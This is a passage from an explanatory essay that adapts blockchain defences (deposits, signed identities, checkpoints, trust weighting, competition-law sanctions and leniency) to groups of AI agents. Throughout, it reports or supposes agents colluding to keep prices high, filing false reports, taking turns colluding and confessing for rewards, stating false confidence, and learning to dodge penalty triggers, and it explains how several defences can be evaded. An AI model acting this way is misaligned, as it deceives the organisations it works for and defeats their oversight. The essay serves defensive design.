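A simpler option is to have all agents submit their answers before seeing anyone else's. Selfish mining depends on reacting to a rival's block, and simultaneous submission makes that impossible. Idowu and colleagues recommend the same arrangement against collusion, by analogy with sealed-bid auctions. Simultaneous submission suits a single round of proposals better than continuous work on a shared codebase, where agents need to see what the others have done.

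### Making identities costly

Proof of work is a remedy for Sybil identities, since extra addresses don't bring a miner any more blocks. An open vote among AI agents could instead require a deposit for each identity. If 100 honest agents vote and each deposit is $10, an attacker needs 101 identities, and therefore $1,010, to outvote them. The deposit protects the vote only if capturing it is worth less than that. Budish's condition similarly compares payments to miners with what an attacker could steal. If the organiser returns the deposits afterwards, the attacker only loses use of the money temporarily, so the organiser also needs a way to recognise abuse and keep the deposit. Honest participants have to pay too, which may drive away those with little at stake.

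Many proposals for AI agents make identities traceable instead of expensive. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a pair of cryptographic keys and records a fingerprint of its identity document on a blockchain. The document lists the agent's public key, abilities and permissions. An agent that receives a message looks up the sender, checks that the document matches the fingerprint, verifies the signature and confirms that the sender may make the request. The blockchain also records each step of a shared task.

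The signatures lift the classical one-third limit on faulty participants, but a majority of properly identified agents can still sign the same wrong answer.

BlockA2A's protection against Sybil identities is narrower. When an organisation moves its existing identities into the system, a committee checks that each one receives only one new identity. This check is only as reliable as the old records, so it may work well for agents registered to employees but badly for agents registered to free email accounts. Creating an identity from scratch requires a key pair and a registration, which took 27.9 milliseconds of processing in Zou and colleagues' tests. A real blockchain would also charge a fee, but the fee can be very small, as the manipulated registry of AI agents shows.

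The system also keeps a reputation score for each agent and flags those that fall below a threshold. The scores are less effective when new identities are easy to create, because an agent with a bad score can return under a new name. In tests by Zou and colleagues, most operations took well under a tenth of a second. They explain which component should respond to each attack but don't report how often the system stops one.

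### Leaving a pool or rejecting a chain

Miners can also respond to a dangerous pool by leaving it. Eyal and Sirer urged responsible miners to abandon large pools until none exceeded the threshold for selfish mining. This remedy depends on miners acting for the good of the currency, and they are also free to join an attacker that pays more. In the Qubic campaign, miners joined for the bonuses and later left in a boycott.

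Participants can also reject a chain, even if it has the most work behind it. During the campaign, Monero's developers asked for comments on temporary checkpoints that would tell the network's computers which blocks to treat as final. *Monero community input needed* explains that the checkpoints could prevent deep reorganisations, but would make the network less decentralised while they were in use. ForkLog describes another option, ChainLocks, in which randomly selected computers confirm the first valid block so that nobody can replace it, even with more computing power.

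Such measures make Monero rely somewhat on trusted parties, which proof of work is meant to avoid. This is not a drawback for a company that runs a team of agents, because the company already has the final say. However the agents vote, it can reject their decision, refuse to reopen accepted work or require every change to pass a fixed set of tests. These tests serve the same purpose as the validity rules that stop a majority of miners from creating coins out of nothing.

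Miners' freedom to leave a pool carries over less well to AI agents. A miner leaves because it can earn money elsewhere or cares about the currency. An agent in a company's team usually has nowhere else to go, and copies of one model may all make the same choice. On open markets for AI work, the agents' owners can leave, so the remedy depends on what the owners want.

### Weighting agents by trust or confidence

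Instead of counting every agent equally, an aggregator could give more influence to those that seem reliable.

Abedini and colleagues identify three ways to protect a group from a stubborn attacker: adding honest agents, making them hold their own opinions more firmly, and making them trust the attacker less. More agents cost more to run, and firmly held opinions make agreement harder, so the researchers designed a defence in which agents adjust their trust in one another during the discussion.

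In their model, suppose five honest agents give equal weight to their initial opinions and to what they hear from others. If they listen equally to everyone, a sixth, stubborn agent gets a fifth of their attention and determines 17% of their final opinions. If they trust it less and halve its share of their attention, it determines 9%. But if the honest agents have no attachment to their initial opinions, they still end up adopting the stubborn agent's opinion, only later, unless their trust in it falls to zero. The delay may be enough if the discussion is short.

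Abedini and colleagues report that the defence worked in their experiments, even against attackers that adapted to it. But their attackers ran on models as capable as the honest agents', and Ko and colleagues found that wrong peers do more damage when they run on a larger model.

Zheng and colleagues used confidence instead of trust. In their system, each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie. Three agents with a confidence of 0.6 in one answer therefore lose to a single agent with a confidence of 0.8 in another.

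The researchers tested two ways to measure confidence. They either asked the agents to state their confidence or trained a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The table shows how many of ten questions a group of seven agents got right when six of them were faulty.

| Network | Questions | Ordinary messages | Stated confidence | Internal activity |
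| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone connected | Maths | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Everyone connected | Safety | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Honest agent at the centre | Maths | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Honest agent at the centre | Safety | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Faulty agent at the centre | Maths | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Faulty agent at the centre | Safety | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Stated confidence made little difference on maths. On safety questions it did much worse than ordinary messages in two of the three networks, probably because the weaker models were confident in their wrong answers.

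The perfect scores in the last column probably overstate how well the other method would work elsewhere, because the classifiers had learned from labelled answers to the same kinds of question. They were right on 84% to 95% of test answers. These groups also ran on different models from the others, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The method needs access to the inner workings of every agent's model, which a company has for models it runs itself but not for agents that belong to someone else.

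Weighting by confidence stops a majority from winning by numbers alone, but it also creates a new weakness. An agent that falsely states a confidence of 1 defeats any number of honest agents at 0.95. The faulty agents in these tests were only weaker models, so the tests don't show how the system would handle a deliberate liar.

### Borrowing from competition law

Economists and regulators have long experience with groups that profit by breaking rules together. Idowu and colleagues sort the measures against such groups into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose an equivalent of each for AI agents.

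Sanctions can lower an agent's score, take away its tools or exclude it from a market. Some experimental evidence supports using them. Chica and colleagues (2024) had simple learning programs set prices for competing platforms, and the programs learned to keep prices high together. A penalty for charging more than the market average reduced this collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it. These programs adjust their behaviour directly to a numerical reward, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model that has finished training would respond.

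Leniency rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Banerjee (2023) proposed a version for pricing programs that guarantees the revenue of the first program to cut its price if the others try to punish it. In theory, every program then tries to cut its price first, and the guarantee never has to pay out.

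A language-model agent may have nothing to confess. If several agents keep prices high because of similar training, it's possible that none of them represents this as an agreement. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents could file false reports about competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward.

Market designers can try to make collusion difficult by delaying information about competitors, hiding agents' identities, replacing participants regularly or using models from different developers. Keppo and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues saw no such benefit from mixing models. Hiding identities also conflicts with other remedies, because agents can't build trust or a reputation if their names keep changing.

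Governance covers the people around the system, who can document how they built each agent, test it in simulation before giving it real work, and keep the team that trains agents from also setting the penalties.

Idowu and colleagues name four general obstacles. It is hard to attribute a joint outcome to one agent or one part of its training. Identities are easy to change, so a developer could alter 1% of a banned model's parameters and release it under a new name. The boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation depends on the setting, and agents with the same training may act alike without coordinating. Agents may also learn to avoid whatever pattern triggers a penalty. Mining has fewer of these problems because the chain's rules define a valid block exactly and a miner cannot copy its computing power.

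### Which remedies need a payoff?

The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Blockchain consensus mechanisms and fragmentation* (2026) states that every blockchain anyone can join uses token payments to keep participants honest. A designer of AI agents can't assume that such payments exist or that the agents will respond to them. The table separates the remedies by whether they depend on such payments.

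| Remedy | Must the agent care about a payoff? | Tests with AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tie-breaking | Yes, to discourage withholding | None known |
| Less credit for late work | Yes | None known |
| Shared credit for the same result | Yes | None known |
| Fines and leniency | Yes | Pricing programs and simulated markets |
| Deposits for identities | No, if money is limited | None known |
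| Signed messages and records | No | Speed, but not success against attacks |
| Weighting by trust or confidence | No | Small groups, with mixed results |
| Fixed tests that override a vote | No | Routine for software, but not tested as a defence against capture |

The remedies that don't depend on payoffs restrict what an agent can do or how much its answer counts. For example, a forged signature fails whether the forger wants money, is following an instruction or picked up a bad habit in training. These remedies mostly address majority capture and false identities. They do little about withholding, because an aggregator can't count, sign or weight information it never receives.

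The missing payoff therefore matters most for withholding. Bonuses for sharing and fines for market division changed agents' behaviour in experiments, but those agents had instructions to increase revenue or profit. In a simpler game, Claude Fable 5 kept inspecting its partner's options even when this lowered its own payoff, so a modest change in rewards might not have affected its behaviour.

A penalty that fails to deter can also do harm. Suppose an agent holds back a sales figure out of habit and sends it an hour late. A rule that ignores late information would not break the habit, and it would deprive the team of the figure. Bitcoin can discard a late block because the block that replaces it serves the ledger just as well. A team that needs one particular fact has no such replacement, so it would do better to keep a second copy where other agents can read it.
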